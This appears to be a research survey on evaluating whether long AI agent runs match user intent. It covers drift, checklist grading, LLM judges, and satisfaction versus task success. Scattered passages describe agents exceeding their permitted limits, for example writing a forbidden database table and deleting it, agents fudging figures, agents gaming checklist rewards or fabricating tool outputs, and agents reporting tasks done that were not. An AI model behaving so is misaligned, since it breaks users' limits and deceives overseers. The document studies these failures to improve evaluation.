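# Measuring whether long agent runs still match what the user intended

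## What the user intended, and how a long run can depart from it

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act. It can run code, query a database or send a message, look at the result, and choose what to do next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and uses roughly this one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version: the system takes a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts, observes the results, revises its plan and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition, while people check on it far less often than it acts. Infrequent checks let misunderstandings go uncorrected for longer. Someone who reads every reply from a chatbot can correct a misunderstanding at once, but someone who leaves an agent to work for three hours may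 return to find that it has affected all of the work.

A run is everything an agent does between receiving a task and handing back a result, and a step is one action in it, such as a tool call or a message. A run can pause for a question to the user without ending. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "episode" for nearly the same thing. It also separates the agent from its harness, the software around the model that executes its tool calls, stores its memory and keeps the loop going. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a test score measures the model and harness together. The survey's definition of a task includes a checkable criterion for when it is complete. Plenty of the work people give agents has no such criterion, or has one that only the user could supply.

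### How long runs last

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can complete is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays experts to do the tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025. Growth has been roughly exponential, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026)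 reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent runs for two hours. Everyday use looked shorter still at the start of the year. In Anthropic's records of its coding agent, Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Those figures describe older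 models, and a stretch ends whenever the agent asks something or the user interrupts, so one run may contain many stretches.

METR designs the tasks it uses to measure the time horizon to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. It contrasts them with ordinary work, which depends on earlier conversations and on things nobody wrote down. The time horizon therefore measures how far an agent gets when the instructions state everything the user wants. When they leave something out, an agent with a longer horizon can build further on a mistake before anyone checks its work.

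### Instruction and intent

This invented example is used throughout. An analyst asks an agent for a quarterly sales report for the board, and the run takes 200 steps. She leaves five things unsaid: that she means fiscal quarters, that sales should be net of returns, which of the company's two databases to use, which currency to use, and how much detail the board likes. She does say that the agent must not alter the database and must leave the recommendation to her. About halfway through the run, she asks the agent to drop one region from the report.

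A user's intent is what she wanted, including what she left out of her instruction. An agent can follow the instruction exactly and still act against her intent. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old".

Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare models, assume this gap away. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, call this the oracle communication assumption: the user's messages always convey the intent accurately and in full. Their own benchmark, Drift-Bench++, makes the gap precise. They write an intent as

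I = (f, C)

where f is the kind of task and C is the set of conditions that the result must meet. A request that omits or distorts a condition expresses some other intent, I_Q. They execute both and compare the outcomes. Leaving out a requirement should let in more acceptable results or otherwise change the outcome, while clumsy wording should change nothing, and they throw away any test case that does not behave as it should.

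This is a useful way to think about the analyst's five omissions. Forgetting to say "net of returns" matters because it changes the total, though it would have been harmless in a quarter without returns. But the method needs tasks whose correct outcome a program can compute, such as buying a product with given attributes under a given price, and nobody has a program that computes the right board report.

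### Guesses, drift and stale requests

Suppose the agent uses calendar quarters, which the instruction didn't rule out. The request was underspecified, meaning that it omitted part of the goal, a constraint, an input or some background that the agent needed to do what the user wanted. The agent could have asked her, but it guessed. In a long run, how much a wrong guess matters depends on when it happens. If the agent settles on calendar quarters at step 5, almost all the later work depends on that choice. When Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by users, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. This figure only roughly indicates how often requests are underspecified, because Claude classified the interruptions and the category combines things the user hadn't said with things the agent got wrong.

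The analyst also stated two limits and never withdrew them. The agent therefore departs from what the analyst intended if it writes a temporary table into the database at step 150 because a query is slow, or closes the report by recommending that the company cut a product line. Such departures can be hard to see in individual steps. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* describes agents whose path gradually diverges from what the user wanted even though each step looks correct. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) attributes such departures to pressure from the agent's context, the accumulated text that the model works from at each step. It reports that many agents drifted under this pressure, although most of the models tested did extremely well on short, single-turn benchmarks.

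An agent can depart from the user's goal while doing only what it has permission to do, such as writing to a database whose password it holds. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) rightly separates whether an agent may use a tool from whether using it at that moment serves the purpose. In October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported agents that had gone beyond what people had asked of them.

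Then the analyst drops a region. Now the intent itself has moved, and an agent that keeps to the original request is wrong because it keeps to it. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), a paper about turning conversations into database queries, has a neat test for this kind of change. Let S_pre be the set of things the user has committed to before a message and S_post the set afterwards. The message counts as a revision only if

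S_pre ⊄ S_post

that is, only if something in the old set has gone. Had the analyst asked for an extra chart, all her earlier requirements would still stand and the agent would have nothing obsolete to act on.

Removing the region is hard because an obsolete requirement may already have produced plans and intermediate conclusions that outlast it, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Users Change Their Minds*. The agent deletes the page about the region but keeps the company total it computed at step 80, which includes the region. The agent can also fail without losing the analyst's message. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) isolates failures in which the agent acts on outdated information even though the current version is in its context, so better retrieval would not fix them.

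### Intent that forms along the way

So far the analyst has always known what she wanted, but often she would not. Suppose she opens a first draft, sees sales broken down by product, and realises that the board will ask about types of customer. Seeing the draft made her want a breakdown by type of customer, so it would be odd to say that she had wanted it all morning and failed to mention it.

The agent can bring such a change about. In Drift-Bench++, Zhang and colleagues let a question from the agent prompt the simulated user to reconsider, and they write the next intent as a random draw:

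I_{t+1} ~ P( · | I_t, b_t, q_t)

Here I_t is the user's current intent, b_t is the patience the user has left, and q_t is the agent's question, if it asked one. The user does not fully state the new intent, so the agent has to discover it. In this setting, by asking a clarifying question, the agent finds out what the user wants but may also change it.

It is hard to say how common this is outside simulations. Anthropic found that 5% of interruptions were to change requirements in the middle of a task. That figure excludes users who waited for the agent to stop before asking for something different, and those who fixed the result themselves. It also doesn't distinguish users who discovered a preference from those who were given new requirements by someone else.

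A test therefore has to specify the time at which the user's intent is judged. A report can match what the analyst wanted at nine but not what she wants at noon, and it seems unfair to mark the agent down for missing a wish she didn't have yet. It seems fairer to mark it down for showing her nothing until step 200, if seeing its work at step 60 would have helped her realize what she wanted.

### What a final score leaves out

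Suppose the total in the agent's report is too high. The agent may have guessed that "sales" meant gross sales, or it may have kept counting the region that the analyst dropped during the run. Or, after several failed attempts to reconcile the two databases, it may have started adjusting the numbers to fit last year's published figures, and so stopped reporting sales. A grader who sees only the total marks all of these as the same failure, though they need different fixes. Asking what "sales" meant at the start would have prevented the wrong guess, but the agent could not have learned about the region then because the analyst had not yet dropped it.

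Passing scores have the same weakness. The agent may have correctly guessed that the user meant fiscal quarters, or it may have written a table the user had forbidden into the database, used it, deleted it, and still turned in a report with no errors.

Chen and colleagues find across the literature they surveyed that a single pass or fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that the field has responded by examining the steps of the run. The problem also affects tests built around one kind of failure. In IntentFlux, the benchmark from *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang and colleagues plant withdrawn requirements that would change the grade if the agent obeyed them. They still caution that a failed case can't be attributed to a particular withdrawn requirement without inspecting the run and the output. To rule out length as the explanation for lower scores, they had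 to build a second set of conversations with the same number of turns and no changes of mind.

Few research groups can pay an analyst to inspect thousands of runs, so many tests use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. When no program can do the grading, they often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades an agent's output or its run. IntentFlux uses one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for both. It is unclear how far such judges can be trusted to identify the cause of a failure. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, two passes of judging agreed at a kappa of 0.67 on whether a failure came from outdated information (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). A judge from another model family agreed at only 0.37.

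### One phrase, several meanings

Papers use "intent drift" to mean different things. In the text-to-SQL paper, it is a change in what the user wants, and the researchers put exactly one such change into every conversation. In IntentFlux, it is the agent's error. A report of "intent drift in 100% of conversations" would therefore describe the test's design in the text-to-SQL paper, but in IntentFlux it would mean that the agent erred in every conversation. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) also applies the term to users, whose wishes may shift over long periods. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a security paper, compares the agent's behaviour with an "Intent Profile" drawn from trusted sources and treats the user's own request as untrusted, so an agent could do exactly what its user had just asked and still count as having drifted.

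| Work | Its term | What the term covers | Term used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (IntentFlux) | intent drift | Replaced or withdrawn parts of the request still influence the result | stale intent |
| *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* | state drift | The agent acts on an outdated fact or constraint although the current one is in its context | stale intent, if the outdated item is part of the request |
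| *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* | user intent drift | The user withdraws or replaces a commitment | changed request |
| *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* | intent drift | The user's wishes shift over time | changed request |
| *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* | intent drift | The agent's path gradually diverges although single steps look correct | goal drift, if the goal has not changed |
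| *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* | intent drift | Behaviour violates the agent's Intent Profile | goal drift, if the agent gradually leaves limits that the user set and kept |

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from a goal that has not changed. Stale intent is a part of the request that the user has replaced or withdrawn but the agent still acts on. When the user changes the request, as the analyst does when she drops her region, the change is not in itself a failure.

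## Writing the request down as a checklist and grading against it

One way to test whether a run matches the user's intent is to write that intent down as a checklist before the run starts. A checklist, which many papers call a rubric, is a list of requirements derived from the request and worded so that a grader can mark each one separately as met or missed. Unlike a single pass or fail, these marks show which requirements the agent missed.

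Testers do most of the work before the run. They find out what the user wants, split it into checklist items, and mark which items the user stated and which she only implied. They also decide which missed items would make the result worthless and what evidence will show whether each item was met. After the run, they grade it against the checklist and then check the grader's judgments.

### From the request to a list

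A checklist drawn only from the analyst's request would miss all five things she left unsaid. Someone has to ask her, and it helps to give her something to react to, such as last quarter's board report. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024, *Who Validates the Validators?*) watched nine practitioners write criteria for grading a language model's output. Two of them graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of the two later said that this had turned up rules missing from the prompt.

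Each item should test one thing, so "Sales are net of returns and in dollars" should be two items. Graders tend to mark a double requirement as met when the output satisfies only half of it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gathered 53,447 cases in which an LLM judge had marked an item as met and three stronger judges all disagreed. In about a third of these cases, the item required two things and the output contained only one.

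Marking each item as stated or implied helps explain why the agent missed it. The agent ignored an instruction if the item was stated, and usually guessed wrong if it was implied. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) further divides implied items into those the agent can look up and those only the user knows. It gives phone agents 130 deliberately incomplete requests, such as one to book the user's usual restaurant. The agent can find the restaurant in the record of past bookings, but only the user knows the size of the party. In the analyst's case, the agent could find the fiscal calendar in old board reports, but she may be the only source for how much detail the board likes.

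Here is a checklist for her report. Her company's fiscal year starts in February, so its second quarter runs from May to July, but the agent reported on April to June.

| | Item | Origin | Evidence | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report covers May to July | implied | final file | code | missed |
| 2 | The figures come from the finance database | implied | record of steps | code | met |
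| 3 | Sales are net of returns | implied | final file, recomputed | code | met |
| 4 | All amounts are in dollars | implied | final file | code | met |
| 5 | The detail stops at region and product line | implied | final file | LLM judge | met |
| 6 | The report gives total sales for the period it covers | stated | final file | code | met |
| 7 | The regional figures add up to the total | implied | final file | code | met |
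| 8 | The commentary agrees with the figures | implied | final file | LLM judge | met |
| 9 | The agent wrote nothing to the database | stated | record of steps | code | met |
| 10 | The report makes no recommendation | stated | final file | LLM judge | met |

If the analyst changes the request during the run, the list has to change too.

### Vetoes and weights

The agent meets nine of the ten items and scores 90%. Its figures are net of returns, in dollars, and add up correctly, but they all cover April to June, which is the wrong three months, so the board cannot use the report. An agent that did nothing would meet items 9 and 10 and score 20%.

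Giving the period a larger weight helps less than one might expect. If it has weight w and every other item has weight 1, the score is

9 / (9 + w)

which is still 75% when w is 3, and drops below half only when the period outweighs the other nine items together. A pass mark has the same trouble. In the scheme that Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, propose, each item has its own weight and its own method of grading, and a task passes when the weighted total reaches a threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 80 out of 100, the analyst's report would pass.

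Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, whose system generates office tasks for training agents, mark some items as essential. They sort items into groups and score each group g as

s_g = p_g × ∏ m_i

where p_g is the share of the group's items that the agent met, and the product runs over the essential items, with m_i equal to 1 for an item met and 0 for one missed. Suppose items 1 to 4, 6 and 7 form a group about the figures, with the period as its essential item. The group scores 5/6 × 0 = 0. If the other four items form a second group of equal weight, the report gets 50%, which is still generous. To decide which runs are good enough to train on, Hao and colleagues use a separate rule under which the agent must meet every mandatory requirement.

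A simple veto would be enough for the analyst's checklist, so that a run fails if it misses a vetoed item, whatever its score. A reasonable test for whether an item needs a veto is whether, if the agent missed it, she could still use the report after five minutes of editing. She could delete a stray recommendation, so item 10 needs only a weight, but she could not fix a report that covers the wrong period, so that item needs a veto. Item 9 should also have a veto because it limits what the agent may do during the run, and a good report does not excuse breaking that limit.

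### Evidence, and the choice between code and a judge

Each checklist item needs a named piece of evidence, because the wrong evidence can hide a failure. For a ban on altering the database, that evidence is the record of the agent's steps. If the agent created a temporary table and then deleted it, the write would appear only in that record, and comparing the database before and after the run would miss it.

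In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), agents either turn 33 design files into working web pages or produce videos and presentations for 183 chapters of teaching material. One LLM judge reads the transcript for planning and recovery from errors, a second compares the transcript with a workflow that experts wrote, and a third compares screenshots of the finished page with the original design. The experts worded the process items as events that a reader can find in the transcript, which are much easier to grade than a statement like "the agent planned well." For example, one item is that the agent creates its file of reusable design settings before it builds any components.

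In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) use GPT-5.4-mini as a judge that reads the log of a run and marks each item yes, no or abstain. The judge may rely on tool outputs and file contents in the log, but not on the agent's own statement that it did something. The score is the number of yes marks divided by the number of yes and no marks, so missing evidence doesn't count as failure. Because a run with only one decidable item can score 100%, they also report the share of items the judge could decide. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. In 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, it gave both runs the same score.

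Code is the better grader whenever a program can compute the answer from the evidence, as it can for dates, totals, currencies and the presence of a write command in the log. An LLM judge is for items that depend on meaning, such as whether a paragraph amounts to a recommendation. The practitioners studied by Shankar and colleagues had similar preferences, wanting code for formatting, counts and required phrases, and a judge for anything fuzzy. In the main study by Qin and colleagues, the benchmark's existing tests covered 82.3% of the 713 items, a new program could have settled another 14.9%, and only 2.8% needed judgment. However, those tasks came with tests, and most office work does not.

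Code can also consistently check the wrong thing. Two of the practitioners had a criterion against hashtags, and the tool gave both a program that looked for the hashtag character. This worked for the one who objected to the symbol, but the other did not want the agent to extract names from hashtags at all, even if it dropped the symbol. Similarly, a date check for the sales report can give the wrong result if the tester types in the wrong dates.

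The choice matters less when the judge can run code. Hao and colleagues give theirs a terminal, so it can open the delivered files and write scripts to recompute results. Of their 99,219 items, 41% need this kind of recomputation. They compared this judge with one that used the same underlying model but only read a text description of the files. Each judge selected runs from the same pool, and the researchers trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each selection. On AutomationBench, a separate set of office tasks, the copy trained on the terminal judge's selection passed 18.33% of tasks, compared with 13.17% for the other copy and 14.33% for the model before this training. The terminal judge wrote only about 11% more text per run, so for items that can be recomputed, giving the judge tools looks well worth the extra text.

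### Average scores and complete successes

A benchmark of long web tasks shows how much the choice of score matters. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks drawn from volunteers' browsing histories, most of which span several websites. Each task has a checklist, with 6.1 items on average. For most tasks, a language model drafted the items and directions for verifying each one, and one of the researchers checked every item. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, met 68.9% of the items on average but met every item in only 44.5% of tasks. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 38.4% and 10.5%. All of these models are now out of date.

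The figures for Opus 4.6 imply that runs that missed at least one item met about 44% of their items on average, so many of them were far from finished. An agent that missed two of six items in every run would have nearly the same overall average but no complete successes. A user would notice that difference immediately, but it would not be visible in the average.

In newer results that Ning and colleagues published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the items about carrying out an action, such as making a restaurant reservation. It met 69.4% of the items about doing it the way the user wanted, and 51.3% of those whose answer it could learn only by asking. It met every item in 47.7% of tasks. Grading only the actions would have made the agent look close to perfect.

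The share of complete successes counts a slip in the commentary the same as a report on the wrong quarter, and it can miss progress in runs that still fail. Qin and colleagues compared pairs of runs with and without a skill, a set of written instructions for a kind of task. In 879 pairs both runs failed, but the checklist score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of those pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. Testers therefore do best to publish the share of complete successes, the checklist score, and the share of runs that broke a veto.

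### Checking the grader

Before anyone relies on an LLM judge, people should grade a sample of the same items. The four research groups that built the checklists above each did some version of this, but compared different things.

| Work | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | LLM judge and people, on single items from 100 runs | 95.7% agreement, kappa 0.89 |
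| Jang and colleagues | LLM judge and people, on single items from 120 runs | kappa 0.79 |
| Jang and colleagues | LLM judge of the whole run and people | kappa 0.51 |
| Qin and colleagues | Checklist scores and people's preferences between two runs | 73.0% agreement, against 61.3% for a single overall score |
| Gupta and Chandwani | Three LLM judges with one another, on 92 runs | kappa 0.60 with expert-written items, 0.46 with model-written items |
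| Gupta and Chandwani | LLM judges and an expert, on individual runs | kappa 0.08 for the product, 0.06 for the process |

Judging a run item by item works better than judging it as a whole. Jang and colleagues' comparison probably overstates the advantage, because their annotators also marked the items one at a time. Qin and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which annotators stated their preferences before they saw the checklist, and found a smaller advantage.

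The results from Gupta and Chandwani need the most caution. The three judges agreed more when grading against expert-written items than model-written ones, but the expert list had four items and the model-written list had eight, so the shorter list may explain part of the gain. The judges also agreed with one another far more than with the human expert. Averaged over many runs, the judges and the expert ranked the same agent last. That may be enough for ranking products, but it isn't enough to tell an analyst whether a particular report is good.

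A judge that approves nearly everything can also reach a high percentage of agreement. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a grammar benchmark in which about 5.5% of the sentence pairs were flawed. The LLM validators agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time but caught only 9% to 20% of the flawed pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%. A validator that approved every pair would have agreed about as often. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found the same tendency in models that checked feedback on buggy programs. Most accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Kappa corrects for some of this, but it is more informative to take only the items that people marked as missed and count how many the judge also marked as missed.

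If unmet items are rare, the tester can plant some. Qin and colleagues took 218 items that their judge had marked as met, replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value, and had the judge grade them again. The judge changed 73.5% of its marks to no and a few more to abstain, but it still marked over a fifth of the items as met, against the evidence. For the sales report, a tester could change the months in a correct copy and check whether the judge changes its mark.

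Disagreement among several judges can show which items are doubtful. Looram and colleagues found that five small models split three to two on about 30% of items, compared with 6% to 12% for five larger models. The small models cost roughly a twentieth as much. A split vote is a good reason for a person to check the item. Models can share a mistake, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems.

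### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Suppose the tester had never learned about fiscal quarters, so the list had only nine items. The agent meets all nine, and both the human grader and the LLM judge mark them as met. The score and the agreement are both 100%, but the report still covers the wrong months. Agreement on items only measures whether the two graders apply the list in the same way, so it doesn't detect missing items. Ning and colleagues know what belongs on the list because they themselves removed the details from the requests, but nobody has that knowledge for a real request.

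Qin and colleagues report a real case very similar to the invented one. An agent analysed sales data in a spreadsheet, and the judge found evidence in the log for all nine checklist items, but the benchmark's own test rejected the saved file. They count the test result as a tenth item, so the failed run scores 0.9. In a case from Hao and colleagues, the judge passed a payroll run on all 29 items. A separate audit of the files found that the agent had withheld tax at 19.5% instead of the required 22%, so it recorded net pay of $77.28 on $96 instead of $74.88. Either no item covered the rate or the judge missed the error, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

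Language models are not yet good at writing complete checklists. *RubricBench* (2026) compared model-written checklists with those of human experts. The best method, which started from general criteria chosen by people, recovered 53.8% of the experts' items. When a request was impossible, the experts' checklist required the answer to state this, while the model's checked for particular software libraries. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing model-written checklists with human ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average over 1,147 difficult comparisons, and that more computing power did not close the gap.

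Hao and colleagues offer the most systematic remedy, a pair of reviews that they run before admitting a task. The source-coverage review traces each original requirement into the files, the request and the checklist, and the task fails if a requirement is missing anywhere it belongs. Comparing only the request with the checklist would miss a requirement that had been dropped from both. In the public-support review, a critic who sees only the request, the files and the checklist confirms that each checklist item follows from something available to the agent.

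For the analyst's request, the first review starts from the notes of the conversation with her and checks that "fiscal quarters" became an item. The second looks for the fiscal calendar in the company's files. If it isn't there, the agent could have learned of it only by asking, so a fair test has to let it ask. Neither review can recover a requirement that she never mentioned to anyone. Qin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which requires every item to quote the task instruction word for word. This keeps invented requirements off the list but does little to find requirements that the instruction leaves out.

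*Rubricon* (2026) looks for such gaps by starting from an answer. One model writes an answer designed to satisfy the current list, an independent reviewer names what the answer still lacks, and another model turns the valid complaints into new items, leaving out those that apply only to that one way of doing the task. A tester could do this by hand, by drafting a report that meets every item and asking the analyst what is wrong with it. This is probably the easiest way to catch a missing requirement, such as the use of fiscal quarters, before the report reaches the board.

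### Overlapping items and items that reward form

A list can also be too long. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use checklists to train agents on long tasks. They point out that two overlapping items count one mistake twice. If the analyst's list also required the right months in the title and a comparison with the right earlier quarter, the agent would fail three items for one wrong guess about the calendar. The researchers instruct the model that writes their items to avoid overlap, and they remove duplicates. Their judge can also mark an item as not applicable, so an agent neither loses nor gains credit for a situation that never arose.

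Some items do depend on others, though, and removing every overlap would lose this information. A total that is correct for April to June is still wrong if the user asked about another period. Hao and colleagues record such dependencies explicitly, and an item earns credit only if the agent also met the items it depends on. If items 3, 6 and 7 depend on the period, the analyst's report earns credit for six items instead of nine. Using the wrong period now fails four items, but the tester chose this by linking them.

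Items about form distort scores in a different way, because models satisfy them almost every time. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined a 16-item scheme for grading Korean essays. Essays by language models beat students' essays by 18.35 points out of 100. Spelling and suitable register accounted for 44.7% of that gap, and every rating of a model's essay gave full marks for spelling. There were only six student essays, so the size of the gap means little, but the pattern is easy to recognise. A tester can find such items by checking how many points each contributes, and then reduce their weight.

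Checklists also tend to reward an output for what it includes. Among the 12,956 items that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, those that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. Listing what a good report contains is much easier than listing the ways it could mislead. The remedy is to include some items that check for accuracy and for the absence of unwanted material, such as "every figure matches the database" or "nothing in the report concerns products the company no longer sells".

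### Agents trained to satisfy the list

These weaknesses grow when developers use the checklist score as a reward in training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this way on medical and science questions, and had three stronger models compare its medical answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. The trained model had learned to write longer answers that covered more checklist items but contained more errors. On a seven-point scale, it gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The judge that supplied the reward was fairly accurate, so misread checklist items are not the main explanation for these results.

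The experiment tested single answers from an old, small model, so its results may not hold for long runs by current agents. Such runs also provide more opportunities for this behaviour. Qin and colleagues warn that an agent trained on their items could learn to fabricate tool outputs that fit the wording of an item.

Several remedies appeared in the second half of 2026. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides random checklist items during training. It also grades the model at intervals with a second, stronger judge and counts the items that only the training judge accepts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with groups in which every item must be met, which makes it harder to earn points by meeting only the easy ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs omitted and vague items before training begins. A tester who had no part in the training can at least withhold the checklist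 from the agent's developers and have someone read a sample of the results without seeing it. If scores rise while that reader's opinion of the results falls, the agent is probably working to satisfy the checklist rather than the user's request.

### Criteria that change while people grade

People do not apply a checklist as consistently as the procedure assumes. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this problem criteria drift. In their study, nine practitioners were checking a hundred outputs in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out well-known names from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of those five at first failed any output with an entry that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One participant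 gave bad grades to outputs they considered acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The study was small and its models are obsolete, but better models do not remove the problem, because it comes from the people doing the grading.

Later work differs on whether to change the checklist after seeing runs. Qin and colleagues freeze the list before the judge sees any run, which makes scores comparable and prevents anyone from fitting the standard to the result. Gandhi and colleagues add items after seeing each batch of runs, because no one writing a list in advance can foresee every way a long run goes wrong. As a compromise, *MetaRubric* (2026) revises items in response to observed errors but preserves what the original items required.

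For a test of intent, a compromise seems best. The analyst grades a few trial reports, revises the checklist freely, and then freezes it for the runs that count. If she later finds a real gap, she issues a new version and regrades every run under it. Gupta and Chandwani number their versions, which let them grade the same 92 runs under two different lists.

The reason for each change also matters. If the analyst accepts gross sales from the sixth report onwards because the first five used them, she has lowered the standard to fit the agents. If she adds something she had wanted all along, the earlier runs missed part of her intent and should lose marks. If a draft gave her the idea, as with the breakdown by customer type, the item belongs only on the list for the next run.

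## Asking the user whether the outcome is what they wanted

A checklist can miss a requirement such as the analyst's fiscal quarters, so it is worth asking her about the result directly. But "Is this what you wanted?" combines four questions, which often have different answers.

Suppose the agent delivers a report to a user on Friday for a board meeting on Tuesday. She is satisfied if the work went smoothly, and she accepts the report if she would show it to the board as it stands. The run succeeded if the report does what she needed, which here means giving the right figures for the right period. If she had to correct the agent five times, she may be irritated but still happy to use the report, while a smooth run can still produce figures for the wrong quarter. Her opinion on Friday may also change by Wednesday, after the board has questioned her about the report.

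| | Question | Who can answer | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Was the user pleased with how it went? | Only the user | Nothing beyond what she saw during the run |
| Acceptance | Would she use the work as it stands? | The user, or someone responsible for the same kind of work | The request and the complete result |
| Success | Did the work do what she needed? | A program, a judge or a colleague for needs she has stated; otherwise the user | The final files, the state of any system the agent changed, the record of steps |
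| Later judgment | Would she still say so after using it? | Only someone who used the result | The original request, her first answers, and what happened since |

### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

Developers of customer-service agents often compare two versions by having each talk to a user simulator, then release the one whose conversations an LLM judge scores higher. They usually justify the judge by showing that it agrees with human satisfaction. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, September 2026) tested whether satisfaction is a good standard for choosing which agent to release. It used τ²-bench, where agents handle retail and airline requests from simulated customers and a program then checks, mostly from the database, whether the agent did the task. Three people each rated the same 150 conversations from 1 to 7, without knowing which agent they were reading or whether it had succeeded,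 and their ratings agreed well.

The panel gave 40 conversations a score of 5 or more. In 23 of those the agent had failed the task:

share of satisfying conversations that failed = 23 / 40 = 57.5%

share of all conversations that failed = 86 / 150 = 57.3%

The two figures are nearly equal, so the panel's satisfaction tells you almost nothing about whether the customer got what he asked for. The first figure is high because more than half the sample consisted of failures to begin with. Forty conversations is not many, and the 57.5% could be off by about 15 points either way. But across all 150, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147, slightly in the wrong direction. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better.

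In one conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple. The agent confirmed his identity, listed the options and told him that both changes were complete. It had made 12 of 13 tool calls correctly but left one order unchanged. The panel gave it 5.5. The researchers also deliberately impaired an agent in several ways. The version they stopped after six steps completed no tasks, yet the panel gave it an average of 4.64, higher than seven of the eight working versions.

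The same paper has a smaller set of maths-tutoring conversations. People rated 31 of them at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those 31 (38.7%) ended in a wrong answer. One tutor got 10 out of 10 for a total of 165 after showing work that implied 330. Bodhwani and colleagues compare the 38.7% with a tolerance of 20%, not with the failure rate of all the tutoring conversations. Without that overall rate, the figure doesn't show whether the high ratings were informative, so it shouldn't be quoted as a second confirmation.

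The main result is good evidence that a satisfaction score can't stand in for a check of the outcome, but weak evidence about whether people can recognise a failure when asked to look for one. The panel's ratings were unrelated to success, but the raters had been told to ignore success and saw only the visible chat. Their written instructions were to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics".

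The raters also read conversations with simulated customers rather than judging the results of their own requests. A real customer knows whether the new flight suits him and eventually finds out what arrived in the post, but his mood may affect his rating. When a model playing an ordinary shopper rated the conversations, its scores for anxious and sceptical simulated customers differed by 1.2 points, although the agents succeeded equally often with both. The runs were also not long, averaging about 31 messages and nine tool calls per conversation across the whole study.

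### What the rater gets to see

Bodhwani and colleagues also used LLM judges that could read the tool calls and the customer's goal, and told them to prioritize company policy and task resolution. In a larger pool of conversations with more capable agents, 40.2% of all tasks failed, compared with 20.0% of the tasks that the main judge accepted. Among tasks accepted by a model that saw only the visible chat and rated how it felt, 32.7% failed.

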